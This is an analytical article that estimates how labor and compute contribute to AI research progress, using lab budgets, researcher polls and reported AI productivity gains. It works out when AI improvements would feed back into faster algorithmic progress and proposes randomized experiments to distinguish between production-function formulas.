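If a laboratory minimizes its costs, the weights of labor and compute can be inferred from its budget. But AI researchers' estimates of how much more progress extra chips would bring usually imply a smaller weight for compute than the budgets do.

### A ninefold gap

In an online discussion of Whitfill and Wu's estimates of σ, a critic guessed that Anthropic would get 1.5 times the output from twice as many researchers, but only 1.18 times from twice as many chips. These guesses imply output elasticities of about 0.585 for labor and 0.24 for compute (since 2^0.585 ≈ 1.5 and 2^0.24 ≈ 1.18), so labor's weight would be about 2.5 times compute's.

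The critic also estimated that Anthropic spends 0.28 times as much on wages as on research compute. The two ratios should be equal for a laboratory that minimizes costs, but they differ by a factor of 2.5/0.28, or about nine. Taken literally, this means that another dollar spent on researchers would buy about nine times as much research as another dollar spent on chips. One of the economists replied that the best available data were OpenAI's reported figures for 2024, which give a spending ratio of 0.7 and reduce the gap to a factor of about 3.6.

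The smaller gap, a spending ratio of 0.7, is much easier to believe than a ratio of 0.28. Under Cobb-Douglas with the critic's weights and constant prices, a laboratory with a ratio of 0.7 could raise its research input by about 20% by moving 30% of its budget from chips to people. A growing company might well overlook that gain. With a ratio of 0.28, the laboratory could raise its research input by about 70% by moving half of its budget, and it would be surprising if a well-funded company missed that.

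Part of the gap may come from how one measures pay. Counting shares as well as salaries, at the ratio Whitfill and Wu assume, raises the cost of labor to 2.5 times the salary bill. The choice of compute figure matters just as much.

Gap between the critic's weight ratio of 2.5 and different spending ratios, by arithmetic:

| Labor and compute spending | Spending ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The critic's estimate for Anthropic | 0.28 | 8.9-fold |
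| OpenAI 2024, salaries and reported research compute | 0.70 | 3.6-fold |
| OpenAI 2024, total pay and reported research compute | 1.75 | 1.4-fold |
| OpenAI 2024, salaries and $4.5 billion of experiment compute | 0.16 | 16-fold |
| OpenAI 2024, total pay and $4.5 billion of experiment compute | 0.39 | 6.4-fold |

Another explanation is that hiring costs more than wages. The critic suspected that training and managing new staff had become the main cost of hiring at OpenAI and Anthropic as they grew. A company may also have to raise everyone's pay to attract more people. If 10% more staff requires a 5% raise for all, the wage bill rises by 15.5%, and each added researcher costs 1.55 times the going wage. This effect alone can't explain a ninefold gap, which would require raising everyone's pay by about 70% to get 10% more staff.

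Laboratories may also buy compute for reasons other than current research, such as earning revenue or saving it for when AI systems do most of the research. They also get some compute through partnerships, such as Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic, perhaps not at market prices. If only a third of the compute spending in the critic's estimate served current research, the gap would shrink from a factor of nine to a factor of three. Counting shares as well would reduce it to 1.2, so these two plausible corrections could explain nearly all of the gap. But if scarcity makes chips worth more than their contract price, the gap is larger than estimated.

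The guess may also be wrong. If the critic had guessed 1.3 times the output for twice the researchers and 1.4 times for twice the chips, the weight ratio would have been 0.78, close to OpenAI's reported spending ratio. The critic took the gap as a sign that one of the paper's assumptions fails, rather than as evidence for an extreme σ. That seems right, and the same doubt applies to cost shares, which are still the best evidence on the weights but could be wrong by a factor of several.

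### What researchers say about compute

A few surveys have asked researchers directly. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), part of the research behind AI 2027, reports two informal polls that asked people how much faster their "overall research progress" would be with ten times as much compute. One poll also asked how much slower it would be with a tenth as much.

Answers to the two polls, with implied compute weights by arithmetic for λ = 1:

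| Poll | Respondents | Change in compute | Median speed of progress | Implied weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 185 | Ten times as much | In the range 1.2–2, toward the high end | 0.08–0.30 |
| Slack, AI safety researchers | 6 | Ten times as much | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Slack, AI safety researchers | 6 | A tenth as much | 0.6 | 0.22 |

All of these weights are far below compute's share of OpenAI's budget, which is 0.59 even with the lowest compute figure. Kokotajlo and Lifland suspected that their respondents used less compute than researchers at leading laboratories, so they lowered the 0.6 to 0.4, which raises the implied weight to 0.40. Davidson and Houlden describe the survey result as "40% slower progress", which matches the Slack median, but the speed-up they take from AI 2027 uses the adjusted figure, which is based on a judgment about frontier researchers rather than on their answers.

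The Slack answers also hint that labor and compute are complements, with σ below 1. Under Cobb-Douglas, if cutting compute to a tenth slows progress to 0.6 times its former speed, ten times the compute should raise it to 1/0.6, or 1.67 times. The median answer was only 1.18, so respondents expected losing chips to hurt much more than gaining chips would help. A σ of about 0.64, with an initial weight of 12% on compute, fits both medians.

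Six people are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the much larger Twitter poll fits Cobb-Douglas better, since 1.67 is in the upper half of its range. The Slack answers also imply that unlimited compute would speed up research by only about 26%, whereas most experts in a 2019 survey expected it to increase progress by at least 50%.

The polls also asked about each person's own research. A researcher who loses most of her chips can still learn from her colleagues' experiments. If the whole laboratory lost the same fraction of its chips, her colleagues would produce fewer results too, so individual answers probably understate what compute is worth to a laboratory.

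*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2022 survey of American AI researchers that received 410 complete and 123 partial responses. When asked what they would spend money on first if the budget of their current or latest project doubled, about 52% said they would hire researchers, programmers or engineers, about a fifth would buy compute, and a similar share would collect or clean data. When asked about their most significant project of the previous five years, 90% rated talent as very or extremely important to its success, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute.

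The survey's overall preference for hiring probably doesn't apply to leading laboratories, so it gives little support to the critic's view that they should hire more people. Two thirds of those who completed the survey worked at universities, where 82% of researchers used computers on their own premises, often already paid for. It makes sense to spend new money on people if the chips are free. CSET, the Georgetown University research center that ran the survey, also reports that heavy users of compute were more likely to make compute their top priority, and leading laboratories are the heaviest users.

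The value of extra researchers also depends on how good they are. In the survey by Kokotajlo and Lifland mentioned earlier, eight AI researchers expected a roughly sixfold gain from replacing median staff with the best, with a factor of 3.25 coming from choosing better experiments. A laboratory that doubles its staff with people like its best researchers would therefore gain far more than one that hires average ones, so a question about "twice the researchers" is hard to interpret unless it specifies how good they are.

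### Reported speed-ups

By 2026, AI was adding to research labor inside AI laboratories, which offered a possible test of the formulas. Anthropic published the best-known figure in April in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document describing the model's abilities and risks. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's researchers estimated that AI had made them roughly four times as productive. In June, Anthropic reported that the number of lines of code merged into the shared codebase per engineer per day had risen about eightfold since 2024. But by September it had not attributed a sustained doubling of its rate of progress to AI.

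These figures measure different things, so they need not conflict. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers one straightforward reading of its title's claim, that Anthropic would do equally well without AI if each technical employee could do four hours' work in every hour. On that reading, research labor has quadrupled while experiment compute is unchanged. The effect on research input depends on labor's weight and on ρ.

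Research input relative to its level without AI, with experiment compute fixed, by arithmetic from the normalized formula:

| Formula | Labor's starting weight | Labor ×2 | Labor ×4 | Labor ×8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CES, ρ = −0.4 | One third | 1.23 | 1.47 | 1.68 |
| Cobb-Douglas | One third | 1.26 | 1.59 | 2.00 |
| CES, ρ = 0.61 | One third | 1.30 | 1.82 | 2.75 |
| CES, ρ = −0.4 | One half | 1.38 | 1.82 | 2.29 |
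| Cobb-Douglas | One half | 1.41 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| CES, ρ = 0.61 | One half | 1.47 | 2.31 | 3.86 |

Even if labor did quadruple, research input would grow only about 1.5- to 1.6-fold under the first two formulas if labor has a third of the weight, and 1.8- to 2-fold if it has half. Progress speeds up by less than that if λ is below 1. Complements with equal weights and substitutes with a third of the weight on labor both give 1.82, so the speed-up alone couldn't distinguish them. Only substitutes with equal weights give clearly more than a doubling, and a λ of 0.8 would reduce that to 1.95. Anthropic's figures are therefore consistent with every formula in the table.

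The fourfold rise is also doubtful. In an earlier internal survey about Claude Opus 4.6, 16 Anthropic employees estimated productivity gains ranging from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152%, or about 2.5 times the productivity without AI. When answers vary this much, a few enthusiasts can raise the mean a lot. Cunningham and colleagues also think the later fourfold figure is very likely too high.

Surveys outside Anthropic give smaller numbers. METR (2026) asked technical workers how much AI had changed the value of their work. They estimated that AI multiplied it by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and forecast a multiple of 2.5 for March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier research in which people overestimated how much AI had helped them. METR also looked at some respondents' public work and found tentative signs that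 the highest estimates were exaggerated.

Estimates of time saved on individual tasks can overstate the gain in productivity. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) covers 5,305 transcripts of seven METR staff members working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and the researcher compared this with the time people actually spent. The savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. The researcher treats these figures as a soft upper bound and believes the true gain in productivity is substantially lower. The figures also cover only tasks done with Claude Code. If a person becomes 13 times as fast at tasks that used to fill half her week and no faster at the rest, she gets through the same work only 1.9 times as fast.

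Lines of code are an even weaker measure of research labor. Engineers may merge more code because AI writes longer programs, or because they now build minor tools they would previously have skipped. Neither change would make experiments eight times as productive.

### What one point of capability must add

Cunningham and colleagues' threshold is 15% more research input for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It doesn't require knowing σ because it concerns only what happens when an AI model gets slightly better.

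The 15% comes from how the index changes with training compute. When training compute rises by one log point (about 2.7-fold), the index rises by about 6.5 points, so a doubling adds about 4.5. The economists assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more training compute, so one more point on the index requires 1/6.5, or about 0.15, log points of algorithmic progress.

Now suppose the index rises by one point and this raises research input by 15%. With their estimated return to research of 1, the extra input eventually makes algorithms about 15% more efficient, which is enough for another point. That point raises research input again, and so on. If each point adds more than 15%, each round of improvements is larger than the last. In symbols, the condition is

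return to research × rise in R per point × 6.5 > 1

where the middle term is in log points. Cunningham and colleagues give an example with two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

The economists' estimate of 9% for recent progress comes from comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, the benefit of AI to engineers was uncertain, and one influential study had found a loss. If productivity quadrupled over those 16 points, it rose by a factor of 4^(1/16) per point, or about 9%. Each additional point would then lead to about 0.6 of another point (0.09 × 6.5), so the gains would shrink from round to round. Feedback would still more than double the eventual effect of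 any outside improvement, such as more training compute.

The calculation is rough, partly because the fourfold gain came from a survey in the Mythos Preview system card, while the index score is for Opus 4.8. It also assumes that research input rose as much as people's productivity. The economists note that research gains are usually smaller than gains on human tasks, because labor is only one input. Under Cobb-Douglas, the estimate falls from 9% a point to about 4% if labor has half the weight, and to 3% if it has a third. Even if research input had risen as fast as merged code, eightfold over 16 points, the gain would have been about 14% a point, still slightly below the threshold.

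But an average over 16 points may hide a recent acceleration. The economists think the gain per point is probably rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. If the Anthropic surveys are right, productivity rose from 2.5 to 4 times its level without AI between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. If research input rose by the same factor, this step would have met the condition as long as the models were less than about three points apart, or less than about 1.5 points apart with half the weight on labor. The surveys are too unreliable to establish that Anthropic crossed the threshold, but they illustrate how the long average could easily miss a crossing.

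σ determines whether the condition, once met, would continue to hold. Under Cobb-Douglas with equal weights, research labor has to grow by about 36% with each point. At ρ = −0.4, the requirement starts at 36%, but it rises to 52% once labor has quadrupled. By the time labor has risen a hundredfold, it must triple with each further point, because each added unit of labor contributes much less to research input. A laboratory could therefore meet the condition for a while and then fall short even though its AI models were still improving as fast as before.

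### Experiments that could separate the formulas

Better data would require deliberately varying the inputs. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each researcher improves algorithms. Random assignment matters because labs normally give the most compute to the most promising projects, which makes compute look more productive than it is.

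Progress relative to a team with the usual compute budget and the same staff, by arithmetic with equal weights and λ = 1:

| Formula | A tenth of the compute | Ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| CES, ρ = −0.4 | 0.24 | 2.4 |
| Cobb-Douglas | 0.32 | 3.2 |
| CES, ρ = 0.61 | 0.46 | 4.6 |

The experiment needs at least three budget levels, because with only two, strong complements could look like Cobb-Douglas with a different compute weight. Plotting progress against compute on logarithmic scales then shows whether the line bends. A straight line would favor Cobb-Douglas. If the line flattens as compute rises, labor and compute are complements, and if it steepens, they are substitutes. A λ below 1 would make the line less steep but not change which way it bends.

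Cunningham and colleagues propose varying AI labor as well. For example, a laboratory could give half its teams ten times the usual inference budget, and within each half give some teams ten times the usual experiment compute. If the extra AI labor multiplies progress by the same factor in both compute groups, the result favors Cobb-Douglas. If it helps mainly the teams with extra experiment compute, labor and compute are complements. If it helps most in the teams with the usual experiment compute, labor and compute are substitutes.

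They would also like a randomized trial of the benefits of better AI models, which would test the 15% condition directly. A one-point difference between models would be hard to detect among a few dozen teams, so a laboratory should compare models that are further apart. With a five-point difference, the condition would require teams with the better model to have slightly more than twice the research input of the others.

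Cunningham and colleagues' manager survey is the cheapest option. Each manager estimates the speed-up from doubling researchers (A), compute (B), and both (C). C measures λ, since doubling both inputs multiplies progress by 2^λ. The ratio of A to B indicates the weights on the two inputs. Comparing C with A × B indicates σ. The two are equal under Cobb-Douglas, while C is larger if the inputs are complements and smaller if they are substitutes.

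With equal weights and λ = 1, though, C is only 5% above A × B at ρ = −0.4 and 7% below it at ρ = 0.61, so rounding can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a manager answers 1.3 for A, 1.4 for B and 1.9 for C. A × B is 1.82, so her answers imply complements, but they would imply substitutes if she rounded C to 1.8. With tenfold increases instead of doublings, C would be 67% above A × B at the first value of ρ and 53% below it at the second, and even rough guesses might reveal differences that large.

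Teams in one company share code and ideas, which weakens all of these tests in practice. A team with little compute can use what a better-equipped team discovers, so comparing the two teams' progress would understate what compute is worth. Ho and Whitfill warn that some experiments may also be impractical, because only a few companies can afford to check whether an algorithm still works at the scale of a frontier training run.

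No laboratory appears to have published results from any of these tests. In their paper of September 15, 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still list surveys and field experiments inside leading laboratories as future work.
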